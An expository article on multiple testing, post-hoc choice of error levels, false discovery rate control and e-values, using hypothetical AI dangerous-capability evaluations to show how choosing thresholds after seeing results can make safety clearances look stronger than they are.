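# Choosing the error level after seeing the results: multiple testing and AI safety evaluation reports

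## Error levels, false discoveries and AI safety evaluations

A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding whether to reject a claim based on a limited set of observations, so it sometimes gives the wrong answer. The test's error level is a limit on the probability of rejecting a true claim. Standard theory requires the analyst to fix that limit before seeing the data. Multiple testing is the branch of statistics for analyzing many tests at once, and it has its own error rates.

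Both subjects are relevant to AI safety evaluation reports, a newer kind of document. Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and publish the results with a judgement about the safeguards the model needs. Those judgements depend on several kinds of threshold, and it matters when the company set them.

### A single test

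Suppose a developer has a large stock of dangerous hacking tasks and would consider a model dangerous if it could succeed on at least 20% of them. Running all of them costs too much, so the evaluators draw 50 at random. The null hypothesis is the statement a test is meant to reject, here that the model succeeds on at least 20% of the dangerous tasks. A rejection, also called a discovery, is a decision that the null hypothesis is false, here that the true success rate is below 20%.

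The model succeeds on 4 of the 50 tasks, or 8%. That is well under 20%, but a model whose true rate is 20% will sometimes have a bad run. If the tasks are independent, the chance that such a model succeeds on four or fewer is

P(X ≤ 4) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(50−k), summed over k = 0 to 4, which is about 0.019.

A model with a true rate above 20% would score this low even less often, so 0.019 is the highest probability of such a result under the null hypothesis. This is the p-value, the smallest error level at which the test would have rejected the null hypothesis if the analyst had fixed that level in advance.

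The error level, written α, is the stated limit on false rejections. With α = 0.05, the analyst rejects at five successes or fewer, because a model with a success rate of exactly 20% scores that low 4.8% of the time, and it scores six or fewer 10.3% of the time. With α = 0.01, the analyst rejects only at three or fewer, so four successes lead to a rejection at 0.05 but not at 0.01.

The phrase "in advance" carries a lot of weight. In the formal definition given by Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, a p-value is a statistic that falls at or below α with probability at most α when the null hypothesis is true, for each α between 0 and 1. That covers any level named beforehand. They illustrate the limits of the definition with a bet. Someone who doubts the null hypothesis picks a number r and pays one dollar for a contract that returns 1/r dollars if the p-value comes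 out at r or lower. The price is fair so long as the doubter picks r before the data arrive. A p-value of 0.019 is the r the doubter would like to have picked, and it would have returned more than fifty dollars, but nobody placed that bet. (The e-values of their title are nonnegative statistics whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, and they correspond to bets that someone really did place beforehand.)

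The choice of null hypothesis determines which mistake the error level limits. If the null hypothesis is that a model is dangerous, the error level limits the chance of declaring a dangerous model safe. In *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on testing language models with imperfect automated graders, the error level likewise caps the risk of certifying an unreliable model. If the null hypothesis is instead that a model gives people no extra help in doing harm, the error level limits false alarms. A missed danger is then a failure to reject, which the error level does not limit. For this case, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. It also rejects treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety, and calls for a separate test of whether the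 effect lies within limits set beforehand.

Sample size also matters when the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1%, with less than a 5% chance of falsely certifying the model, requires 299 roughly independent prompts with no harmful responses. The calculation is the same as above, and 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Fifty clean responses would give a p-value of about 0.61, so a perfect score on a test of that size provides almost no evidence against a 1% rate.

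### Many tests

Evaluators usually run more than one test. If they run 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level and every null hypothesis is true, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. When each null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous in a particular respect, a model that is dangerous in all 20 respects would more likely than not get a clean result in at least one of them.

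Statisticians use two main error rates to limit such mistakes. Let R be the number of discoveries in a study and V the number of those that are false. The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of making at least one false discovery, P(V ≥ 1). The simplest way to keep it at or below α is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of m hypotheses at α/m. With 20 tests and an overall level of 0.05, a p-value must be 0.0025 or lower to count as a discovery.

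Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict target. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, the share of a study's discoveries that are false, or zero if there are no discoveries. Nobody can observe it because nobody knows V. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP, its average over imagined repetitions of the whole study. A study with an FDR of 0.05 can therefore still produce a list in which half the discoveries are false, provided such lists are rare enough.

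If every null hypothesis is true, any discovery makes the FDP equal to 1, so the FDR equals the FWER. Otherwise the FDR is the same or lower. A method that limits the FWER therefore also limits the FDR, but the reverse does not hold. In *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, Xu, Solari and colleagues (2026) write both rates as the expected value of a loss. For the FDR, the loss is the FDP. For the FWER, it is 1 if the list contains any false discovery and 0 otherwise.

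The appropriate rate depends on how the list will be used. De Heide, a statistician at the University of Twente, describes the FWER as useful in confirmatory studies but often too conservative for exploratory work such as screening thousands of genes, where the FDR is now standard. Benjamini and Hochberg's criterion is whether a single false rejection is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. By that criterion, the FWER seems appropriate for a release decision, at least when each null hypothesis is that a different danger is present, because one false clearance may be enough to put a dangerous model into use.

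How a correction for multiple testing affects safety also depends on the null hypothesis. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* advises lenient corrections because Bonferroni can hide real risks. That is right when rejecting the null hypothesis means concluding that a model is dangerous, but when it means concluding that the model is below the dangerous level, a strict correction makes the model harder to clear.

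### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure limits the FDR at a level α that the analyst has fixed in advance. It runs as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank i with iα/m.
3. Find the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below that figure, and reject the null hypotheses at that rank and at every rank before it. If there is no such rank, reject nothing.

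Say the hacking test above is one of five independent tests, each for a different risk area, and that the five p-values are 0.012, 0.019, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.310. With α = 0.05 the comparison looks like this:

| Rank | p-value | iα/m | At or below? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.01 | No | Reject |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.02 | Yes | Reject |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Reject |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No | Do not reject |
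| 5 | 0.310 | 0.05 | No | Do not reject |

The largest rank that passes is 3, so the analyst rejects three null hypotheses, including the one at rank 1, whose p-value is above its own threshold. Testing each hypothesis at 0.05 without correction would have given four rejections. The Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value of 0.01 or lower, would have given none.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated their method with 15 comparisons from a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. Bonferroni gave three rejections and BH gave four. The fourth, with a p-value of 0.0095, was the reduction in deaths, which the trial's researchers had already announced without correcting for multiple testing.

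Benjamini and Hochberg also showed that BH amounts to choosing a common p-value cut-off after seeing the data. The analyst picks the cut-off a that gives the most rejections, r(a), while keeping m × a / r(a) no greater than α. In the example, a = 0.028 gives 5 × 0.028 / 3, about 0.047, which is allowed, while a = 0.045 gives 5 × 0.045 / 4, about 0.056, which is not. The cut-off therefore depends on the data, but α does not. If an analyst saw that the fourth area had narrowly missed and raised α to 0.06, they would get four rejections, but the theorem would no longer apply.

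BH also requires assumptions about how the tests are related. The 1995 proof covers independent tests, and later work extended it to a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, p-values tend to be small together. Tests that share tasks or an automated grader may not be independent, so an evaluator who wanted to use BH on them would have to argue that they meet the positive dependence condition. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) describes BH as still the main method for controlling the FDR, but the paper's "closed BH" works under the same conditions and never makes fewer discoveries. BH can be improved because it holds the FDR at α multiplied by the share of null hypotheses that are true, which is stricter than necessary.

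### What an evaluation report contains

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) observe in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that most leading AI developers now publish their safety evaluations of new models. These documents have names such as system card, model report and risk report. They typically cover several risk areas, including biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to work without supervision. For each area, the developer describes the tests, gives scores, compares them with a threshold or human baseline, and draws a conclusion about the model's capabilities and the safeguards it needs.

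*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives the most detailed account of what such a report should contain. Its 28 criteria cover the number of test items, the version of the model, the effort made to draw out its full ability, the uncertainty of the scores and the performance of human experts. Two criteria concern timing. Developers should say which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability, and whether they defined those ranges before or after running the test. They should also say what results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they had registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible outside party. In one of the standard's invented examples, a score below 60%, the level of human novices, is strong evidence against expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting,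 while a score of 60% or more calls for further testing.

Conclusions in AI safety evaluation reports are often stated in words and draw on several kinds of evidence. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described how it had made a capability threshold testable, reported task results, a staff survey and external testing, and then gave its conclusion. In July 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research and development, partly because the model was not close to replacing the company's own researchers.

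Outsiders have limited means of checking such conclusions. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, and that similar practices were common across the industry. Readers therefore depend on the developer's account of how it ran the tests and when it set each threshold.

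### Three meanings of "threshold"

The word "threshold" has three meanings here. The first is the error level, such as 0.05. The second is the score cut-off at which an evaluation counts as passed or failed, such as the 20% in the hacking example or the 60% in the laboratory one. The third is the capability threshold, a developer's description of an ability that triggers stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives examples such as helping to develop biological weapons or automating AI research. Developers commit to testing whether a model is approaching such an ability and, if it is, to tightening security and limiting what users can do with the model.

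In the invented example of 4 successes in 50 tasks, the p-value for the hypothesis that the model succeeds on at least 20% of the tasks is 0.019. The developer can therefore reject that hypothesis at an error level of 0.05 but not at 0.01. Lowering the error level reduces the tolerated risk of a false clearance but leaves the p-value and the evidence unchanged.

Lowering the score cut-off from 20% to 10% changes the null hypothesis to "the model succeeds on at least 10% of dangerous tasks". The same four successes then give a p-value of 0.43, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis at any customary level. Raising the cut-off to 25% reduces the p-value to 0.002. A developer might also skip the test and compare the score directly with the cut-off, but that comparison has no stated error level. A model that succeeded on 9 of 50 tasks, or 18%, would pass a 20% cut-off even though the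 p-value is 0.44.

Changing the capability threshold does not change these numbers. Suppose the 50 tasks are single steps in attacks on company networks, and the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards for a model that can "carry out a complete attack unaided". A success rate below 20% on the steps is decent evidence that the model falls short of that threshold. If the developer rewrites the policy to cover a model that can "give a beginner useful help with any step", the four successes suggest that the model meets the new threshold. The test still rejects its null hypothesis at 0.05, but the rejection no longer supports a decision to go without the stronger safeguards.

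The safest course would be to fix the error level, the score cut-off and the capability threshold before testing begins. McCaslin and colleagues recommend registering interpretations in advance to stop developers from changing their criteria afterwards, though they accept that an interpretation may have to change when new factors come to light, provided the developer says so. Xu and colleagues show that, with suitable methods, an analyst can safely choose the list of discoveries, the error rate and, under certain conditions, the error level after seeing the data. This leaves the question of which of the three choices an AI developer may still make once it has test results, and on what conditions.

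## What goes wrong when the error level is chosen after the results

A p-value can pass one customary error level and miss a stricter one, as in the hacking example. If nobody knows which level the analyst chose beforehand, it is tempting to report whichever one suits the result. Koning (2025), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, calls this α-hacking and notes that outsiders usually cannot detect it, because analysts choose the level in private. The data and the p-value stay the same, but the stated level no longer limits the probability of a false positive.

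### Size distortion

The size of a test is its actual probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis. Koning defines the size distortion as the size divided by the stated level, which should be at most 1. A test with a stated level of 0.01 and a size of 0.02 has a distortion of 2. A test with a stated level of 0.10 and a size of 0.11 has a distortion of only 1.1, although its size also exceeds the stated level by 0.01.

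When the level depends on the data, each level the analyst might report has its own size: the probability of a rejection, given that the analyst reports that level and the null hypothesis is true. The expected size distortion is the average of the resulting ratios, weighted by how often the analyst reports each level. Koning shows that it simplifies to

E[1{p ≤ A} / A],

where A is the reported level and 1{p ≤ A} equals 1 if the analyst rejects and 0 if not. In other words, each study of a true null hypothesis scores zero if it ends without a rejection and 1/A if it ends with one, and the expected distortion is the average score. With a level fixed at 0.05, 5% of studies score 20 and the rest score zero, so the average is exactly 1.

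### Choosing between two levels

Suppose an analyst reports a level of 0.01 if the p-value is 0.01 or lower, and 0.05 otherwise. When the null hypothesis is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Out of 1,000 such studies, about 10 will have p-values of 0.01 or lower and score 1/0.01 = 100 each. About 40 more will have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 and score 1/0.05 = 20 each. The total is 1,800 across 1,000 studies, so the expected distortion is 1.8.

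For any two levels a1 and a2, with a1 the smaller, the same calculation gives

a1 × (1/a1) + (a2 − a1) × (1/a2) = 1 + (a2 − a1)/a2.

Hemerik and Koning (2025), in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, apply this formula to the levels 0.005 and 0.05 and get an expected distortion of 1.9. For an analyst who plans to use 0.05 but raises the level to 0.10 when nothing is significant, the formula gives 1.5.

The distortion is worst at the smaller level. In the first example, the analyst reports 0.01 only when the p-value is 0.01 or lower, which always leads to a rejection. So if the null hypothesis is true and the reported level is 0.01, the probability of a false rejection is 1, a hundred times the stated level. (Many rejections reported at 0.01 will still be correct, because their null hypotheses are false.) When the reported level is 0.05, the probability of a false rejection under a true null hypothesis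 is 4/99, or about 0.04, because p-values of 0.01 or lower are reported at the other level. This is about 0.81 times the stated level. Averaging the two ratios, weighted by how often each level is reported when the null hypothesis is true, gives 1.8 again.

| What the analyst does | Chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis | Expected distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
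| Reports 0.01 if possible, otherwise 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Reports 0.005 if possible, otherwise 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Reports 0.05 if possible, otherwise 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Reports the p-value itself, up to 0.05 | 0.05 | Infinite |

The table shows that more false rejections do not always mean a higher expected distortion. Moving down from 0.05 to 0.01 adds no false rejections but makes some of them look better supported than they are. Moving up from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the number of false rejections, yet its expected distortion is lower because the analyst reports the higher level. If the null hypothesis is that a model is dangerous, each false rejection clears a dangerous model, so moving up is riskier for a reader who acts on every clearance regardless of its level.

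These figures assume an exact p-value. The hacking test is slightly stricter than its stated levels. At 0.01, for example, it rejects only 0.57% of the time for a model with a true success rate of 20%. The expected distortion from choosing between 0.01 and 0.05 is then about 1.4. Koning gives an example with a much more conservative p-value, which half the time equals 1 regardless of the data. The same α-hacking then has an expected distortion of 0.9. So choosing the level late can be harmless if the test is conservative enough, but statisticians ordinarily design tests to be no more conservative than necessary.

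The distortion at a single level can reach 100. Koning considers requiring a distortion of at most 1 at every level, rather than on average, but finds this too strict to be useful. Suppose an analyst reports 0.02 whenever the p-value is 0.01 or lower, and 0.01 otherwise. This is more cautious than using 0.01 throughout, yet every report at 0.02 is a rejection, so the distortion there is 50. The expected distortion is 0.5, which seems a fairer description. Koning also proves that a test can meet the stricter requirement for every possible late choice only if it never rejects at any level below 1. However, averaging allows a large distortion at one level to be offset by a small one at another, so it gives little assurance to someone holding a single report marked 0.01.

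### Rejecting at the p-value

The extreme form of α-hacking is to report the p-value as if it were an error level chosen in advance. In the hacking example, the developer would claim to have ruled out a success rate of 20% or more "at an error level of 0.019".

With two levels the expected distortion is always below 2, but each extra level adds to it. An analyst who can choose among 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 has an expected distortion of 1 + 0.9 + 0.8, or 2.7. Hemerik and Koning consider an analyst who can report any level up to a cap C. She reports the p-value if it is below C, and C otherwise. The expected distortion is then the integral of 1/x from 0 to C, which is infinite. The p-values between 0.005 and 0.05 contribute about 2.3 to it, and those between 0.0005 and 0.005 contribute another 2.3. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, because its p-values are ten times rarer but their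 distortion is ten times larger. A cap does not prevent this, because the infinite total comes from the very small p-values.

The expected distortion is finite when a test has a limited number of possible results. In the hacking test, only six results (zero to five successes) allow a rejection at 0.05 or lower. If the developer reports the p-value as the level in each of those cases, the expected distortion for a model with a true rate of 20% is about 4.9. That is still far above 1, and it grows as more tasks make smaller p-values possible.

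### Why a single conventional level helps

Few researchers can prove when they chose their error level. Hemerik and Koning argue that significance testing still works in most fields because everyone in the field uses the same level, usually 0.05, so the level cannot depend on anyone's data.

Hemerik and Koning worry about what happens when a field has two standards. In 2018, 72 scientists proposed lowering the threshold for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. If the whole field switched at once, the level would still be independent of the data. But if only some journals switched, a researcher could choose a journal based on her p-value without doing anything that looks like cheating. If she found 0.003, she could submit to a journal that requires 0.005, and if she found 0.03, to one that accepts 0.05. Hemerik and Koning stress that this differs from publication bias, because it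 undermines the individual researcher's test even if every result gets published. Confidence intervals have the same weakness, since they also need a level fixed in advance.

The argument is persuasive as a warning, but Hemerik and Koning offer no data on how often researchers behave this way. Their figure of 1.9 applies to a researcher who takes the smaller level whenever she can. A shared level also leaves other sources of error. Koning points out that a fixed threshold encourages p-hacking, in which researchers adjust the analysis until the p-value falls below it, and makes results that miss the threshold less likely to be published.

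Hemerik and Koning mention three remedies. Journals or funders could require researchers to register their error level before the experiment, which seems necessary because researchers may lack the incentive or awareness to do so unprompted. Researchers could replace p-values with e-values, which keep the expected distortion at or below 1. Or they could use Bayesian methods. These need no error level and give a probability that the null hypothesis is false, but they require a prior distribution that often rests on subjective judgement.

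### Raising the level until enough hypotheses fall

An analyst running many tests often has a target number of discoveries in mind. *Discovery-Targeted False Discovery Rate Control* (Gao, 2026) gives an example from breast cancer research, with data on 3,170 genes in 15 tumours. An investigator wants about 50 genes for follow-up work and would accept an FDR of up to 0.50. BH gives no discoveries at level 0.05 and nearly 200 at 0.50. The investigator might be tempted to raise the level gradually until BH rejects at least 50 hypotheses. At about 0.22 BH rejects 51, and the investigator would then report 51 genes with an FDR of 22%.

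Gao calls this BH inversion and shows that it has no FDR guarantee. The counterexample is short. Suppose every null hypothesis is true, the p-values are independent and exact, and the analyst raises the level until BH rejects at least one hypothesis:

1. The procedure always ends with at least one discovery, and every discovery is false, so the FDP is always 1.
2. The reported level is at or below some number q exactly when BH at level q would have rejected something.
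3. When every null hypothesis is true, the probability of that is the FDR of BH, which is q.

The reported level is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One study in 20 will report an FDR of 0.05 or lower, and all of its discoveries will be false. The ratio of the FDP to the reported level has an infinite expected value, as it does for an analyst who rejects at the p-value, and the two procedures are identical when there is only one hypothesis.

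In the earlier example of five risk areas, BH clears no areas until the error level reaches about 0.047, where it clears three. A developer determined to clear something would choose that level and report three clearances with an FDR of 0.047. If the model were at the dangerous level in all five areas, the developer would always find something to clear, and every clearance would be false.

It is fair to object that true null hypotheses across the board are the worst case. Katsevich and Ramdas (2018), in *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion*, give a result that limits the damage more generally. For the k smallest of m p-values, BH in effect estimates the FDP as m times the kth p-value, divided by k. They show that, with independent p-values, the probability that the true FDP is x or more times this estimate anywhere along the list is at most 1/x, and that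 the median of the worst ratio is at most 2. Gao's counterexample reaches both limits exactly. So in at least half of all studies the true proportion is no more than double the estimate, wherever the analyst stops. For the breast cancer list, doubling would mean 44% instead of 22%. That may be tolerable for choosing genes to study further, but it is a different and weaker promise than an FDR of 22%. (Gao also proposes a replacement for BH inversion that does keep the FDR at or below the reported level.)

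### Trimming the list

Analysts also keep the error level fixed but change the list of discoveries. Katsevich and Ramdas describe researchers who drop discoveries that do not fit their scientific expectations, or add hypotheses that narrowly missed the cut-off. Both practices can lead to too many false positives, because the FDR guarantee covers only the list that the procedure returned.

Dropping discoveries also does harm, though less obviously, because it sounds cautious. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 kinds of hacking task, and each null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at least 20% of the time. On 90 of them the model is so weak that rejection is certain. On the other ten its true success rate is exactly 20%, so any clearance there is false. The 90 certain rejections fill the first 90 ranks. With α = 0.05, the smallest remaining p-value then only has to be at most 91 ×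 0.05/100, or 0.0455. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false clearance is 1 − 0.9545^10, about 37%.

For the full list this is acceptable, since one false clearance among 91 is about 1%, and the FDR is only 0.005. But suppose the developer decides the 90 easy cases are not worth mentioning and reports only what is left. Any clearance on the shorter list is false, and the list's FDR is 37%. According to *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025), Finner and Roters showed in 2001 how researchers can "cheat with FDR" in this way, intentionally or not. If the list came from a method that controls the FWER, trimming it does no harm, because removing discoveries cannot add a false one.

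Researchers in bioinformatics often use a "volcano plot", which shows effect size against statistical significance, to discard significant findings with small estimated effects. *The e-Partitioning Principle* points out that the procedure then no longer controls the FDR. Control is also lost if the analyst keeps only the strongest results and decides how many to keep after seeing them. In the example of five risk areas, BH at 0.05 cleared three. If the developer then kept only the area with the lowest p-value, 0.012, the estimated FDP would be 5 × 0.012, or 0.06, which is above the stated level.

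Xu and colleagues looked for a way to let BH users choose among several lists without an extra penalty, but the constructions they studied offered no real choice unless BH rejected every hypothesis. The problem is easier when the analyst knows in advance how the list will be trimmed. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2018) proposes a method called Focused BH, in which the analyst specifies the filter beforehand and the procedure sets its p-value cut-off by estimating the FDP of the filtered list. In the example of 100 task types, the procedure would count only clearances among the ten harder ones when setting the cut-off, so the 90 easy rejections could no longer loosen it.

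## E-values and error control at a level chosen late

An ordinary p-value keeps the size distortion at or below 1 for each error level separately. An analyst who picks the level after seeing the data needs a limit that holds for all levels at once, and e-values provide one. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, and large values are evidence against that hypothesis. If the null hypothesis covers many possibilities, as "at least 20%" does, the expected value must be at most 1 under each of them.

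### A bet against the null hypothesis

Ramdas and Wang explain the definition as a contract between a forecaster, who believes the null hypothesis, and a sceptic, who doubts it. Before the data arrive, the sceptic sets the payout for each possible result and pays one dollar for the contract. The forecaster will agree if the average payout would be at most one dollar if the null hypothesis were true. Any list of payouts meeting this condition is an e-value. If the sceptic turns her dollar into 20, either the null hypothesis is false or she was lucky.

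In the hacking test, the null hypothesis is that the model succeeds on at least 20% of dangerous tasks. Suppose the sceptic thinks the true rate is 10%. She bets her dollar on the first task and all the money she has on each later task. Her money halves whenever the model succeeds and grows by 12.5% whenever it fails. If the true rate is exactly 20%, the average multiplier per task is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is higher, she loses money on average. After 4 successes and 46 failures she has 0.5^4 × 1.125^46, or about 14.1 dollars, so the e-value is about 14.1.

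The two multipliers are likelihood ratios. Each is the probability of the result at a rate of 10% divided by its probability at 20%, which is 0.1/0.2 for a success and 0.9/0.8 for a failure. When the null hypothesis specifies a single distribution, a likelihood ratio against it is always an e-value. Write p0(y) for the probability of result y under the null hypothesis and p1(y) for its probability under the alternative. Then, under the null hypothesis,

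E[p1(Y)/p0(Y)] = Σ p0(y) × p1(y)/p0(y) = Σ p1(y) = 1.

An e-value lets the analyst choose the error level after seeing the results, but the sceptic still has to choose her bet in advance. With 4 successes in 50, her best bet would have been on a rate of 8%, which would have paid 15.9 dollars. If she could always pick the best rate up to 20% after seeing the score, her average payout for a model with a true rate of 20% would be about 3.5 dollars, so no forecaster would sell her that contract for one dollar.

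### The guarantee and its proof

To test with an e-value, the analyst rejects at level α when e is at least 1/α. That means 20 or more at a level of 0.05, and 100 or more at 0.01. This rule has post hoc validity: the expected ratio of the error to the reported level is at most 1, however the analyst chose the level. The proof takes two lines:

1. If the analyst rejects at level α, then 1/α is at most e, and if she does not, the ratio is zero. Either way, 1{e ≥ 1/α}/α ≤ e, whatever α is.
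2. So for any reported level A, E[1{e ≥ 1/A}/A] ≤ E[e] ≤ 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

The first line holds for every possible data set and every level, so it doesn't matter how the analyst chose A or whether she could explain the choice. With an e-value of 14.1, she can report a rejection at 0.10 or at 1/14.1 (about 0.071), but not at 0.05. Fixing a level α in advance is one way of choosing it, so the rule also limits the probability of a false rejection to α in that case.

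The proof also suggests a repair for the α-hacking analyst who reports a level of 0.01 if she can and 0.05 otherwise. Her expected distortion was 1.8, so she can restore the guarantee by multiplying both levels by 1.8 and reporting 0.018 or 0.09. This amounts to using an e-value of about 55.6 when the p-value is 0.01 or lower, 11.1 when it is between 0.01 and 0.05, and zero otherwise. Its expected value is 0.01 × 55.6 + 0.04 × 11.1, which is 1. The repair does not work for an analyst who rejects at the p-value itself, because her expected distortion is infinite.

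### Post hoc p-values

Only e-values give this guarantee. Koning defines a post hoc p-value as one for which the rule "reject when p ≤ α" is post hoc valid. The ratio is largest when the analyst reports p itself as the level, because p is the smallest level at which she rejects, and the ratio is then 1/p. If the guarantee holds for that choice, it holds for all others. So p is a post hoc p-value exactly when E[1/p] ≤ 1 under the null hypothesis, which means that 1/p is an e-value.

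An analyst with a post hoc p-value can therefore legitimately "reject at level p". Ramdas and Wang point out that she does not need to have fixed the level in advance, as she would with an ordinary p-value. In the hacking example, the post hoc p-value is 0.071 and the ordinary one is 0.019. Ramdas and Wang consider it unfair to compare two such numbers directly, because the post hoc p-value has a stronger guarantee.

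Post hoc p-values can be greater than 1. If the model had succeeded on eight tasks, the e-value would have been 0.55 and the post hoc p-value 1.8. A useful post hoc p-value must be able to exceed 1. If it never did, 1/p would never fall below 1, and 1/p could average 1 only if p always equalled 1. Koning explains that p is a level, and levels, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

### Why an average, and why a ratio

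Post hoc validity limits the expected distortion but allows a large distortion at particular levels. Koning proves that limiting the maximum distortion instead would leave no useful test. If an analyst reports her p-value as the level, she always rejects, so the distortion at each reported level a is 1/a, which is at most 1 only if a is at least 1.

The maximum distortion is also sensitive to tiny changes in the level. Suppose an analyst reports a level of 0.0499 when the p-value is at or below 0.0499, and a level of 0.05 otherwise. This is almost the same as fixing the level at 0.05, and her expected distortion is 1.002, but her maximum distortion is about 20.

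Distortion could also be measured as a difference instead of a ratio, by requiring that the size minus the reported level average at most zero, counting only levels that lead to a rejection. Koning shows that this produces a different theory, in which the condition for rejecting at p is that p averages at least 1 under the null hypothesis. An exact ordinary p-value averages one half, so doubling it would be enough, and the developer in the hacking example could then reject at just under 0.04.

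That condition is too weak. For example, a statistic could equal 0.01 half the time and 1.99 the other half, regardless of the data. It would average 1 but reject a true null hypothesis at the 0.01 level half the time. Among the generalised averages that Koning compares, the requirement that 1/p average at most 1 is the weakest that still guarantees ordinary validity at a fixed level. This seems a better reason for using the ratio than the intuition that the same excess matters more at a low level than at a high one.

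### Losses set after the data

The decision people want to base on a study often changes after it is done. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2024) gives the example of a vaccine trial meant to settle whether to vaccinate everyone over 60. The result is much stronger than expected and the virus is spreading faster, so officials consider vaccinating everyone over 40 instead. If the vaccine does not work, vaccinating this larger group would be a worse mistake.

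Grünwald replaces the error level with a limit, ℓ, on the expected loss when the null hypothesis is true. An error level of 0.05 corresponds to a false rejection with a loss of 20ℓ, since making that mistake 5% of the time gives an average loss of ℓ. Lower error levels correspond to mistakes with larger losses.

The obvious way to use a p-value here is to take the most drastic action for which p times the loss is at most ℓ. Suppose that acting on a useless vaccine costs 20ℓ if officials vaccinate the over-60s, 100ℓ for the over-40s and 500ℓ for the whole population. They would then take these actions at p-values of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002 or lower. The expected loss is

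0.04 × 20ℓ + 0.008 × 100ℓ + 0.002 × 500ℓ = 2.6ℓ.

This breaks the limit even though the officials fixed every loss in advance. Having more than two possible actions is enough.

In a second example, the options depend on the data. Officials consider only the mild action if the p-value is above 0.02, only the middle one if it is between 0.001 and 0.02, and only the drastic one if it is below 0.001. Grünwald puts the expected loss at 3ℓ. That seems too high, because it includes p-values between 0.01 and 0.02, where his rule would not allow the middle action. Without them, the expected loss is 2ℓ, still twice the limit.

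With an e-value, the rule is to take the most drastic action whose loss under the null hypothesis is at most e × ℓ. The same two-line proof applies. Whatever the options are and whoever chose them, the loss is at most e × ℓ. Under the null hypothesis, the expected value of e is at most 1, so the expected loss is at most ℓ.

The options can appear years later. Grünwald imagines a company that finds a 15-year-old report on a drug. The original researchers tested the drug at level 0.05, but production was too expensive. Production is now cheap enough that the company would go ahead if the evidence met a level of 0.01. The company can act on an e-value above 100 and keep the guarantee, but if the report gives only a p-value below 0.01, the expected loss from acting this way has no clear limit.

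The analyst must still choose her e-value (the payout for each possible result, not the payout she ends up with) before seeing the data, and she must set ℓ independently of the data. Grünwald suggests setting ℓ to the loss from doing nothing when action was needed. The e-value limits the average loss over all studies of true null hypotheses, including those that led to no action. Grünwald warns that this does not mean at most 1% of the studies reporting a level of 0.01 or lower make a false rejection. That claim would require prior probabilities that everyone could trust.

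### Which rules are worth using

A rule that never rejects is post hoc valid but useless, so validity alone does not make a rule good. In *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2026) ask which valid rules cannot be improved.

They model the late choice as an adversary, a function that takes the data and returns a loss or, equivalently, an error level. The α-hacking analyst is one example. A level fixed in advance is another, which returns the same level for all data. A rule sees both the data and the level before deciding whether to reject. It is safe if the expected loss from false rejections is at most 1 against every possible adversary. A safe rule is admissible, relative to a chosen set of adversaries, if no other safe rule avoids missed detections at least as well against all of them and better against at least one.

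Admissible rules must rest on e-values, for the following reasons (leaving aside rules that reject at random):

1. For any safe rule and any data set, find the smallest level at which the rule would reject, and let E be 1 divided by that level. If the rule would not reject at any level, let E be zero.
2. An adversary could always return that smallest level. Since the rule is safe against this adversary, the expected value of E is at most 1, which makes E an e-value.
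3. By construction, the rule never rejects at a level below 1/E. If it also fails to reject at some level above 1/E, the analyst can add that rejection without changing E. The new rule is still safe and detects more, so the old one was not admissible.

An admissible rule therefore rejects exactly when E is at least 1/α.

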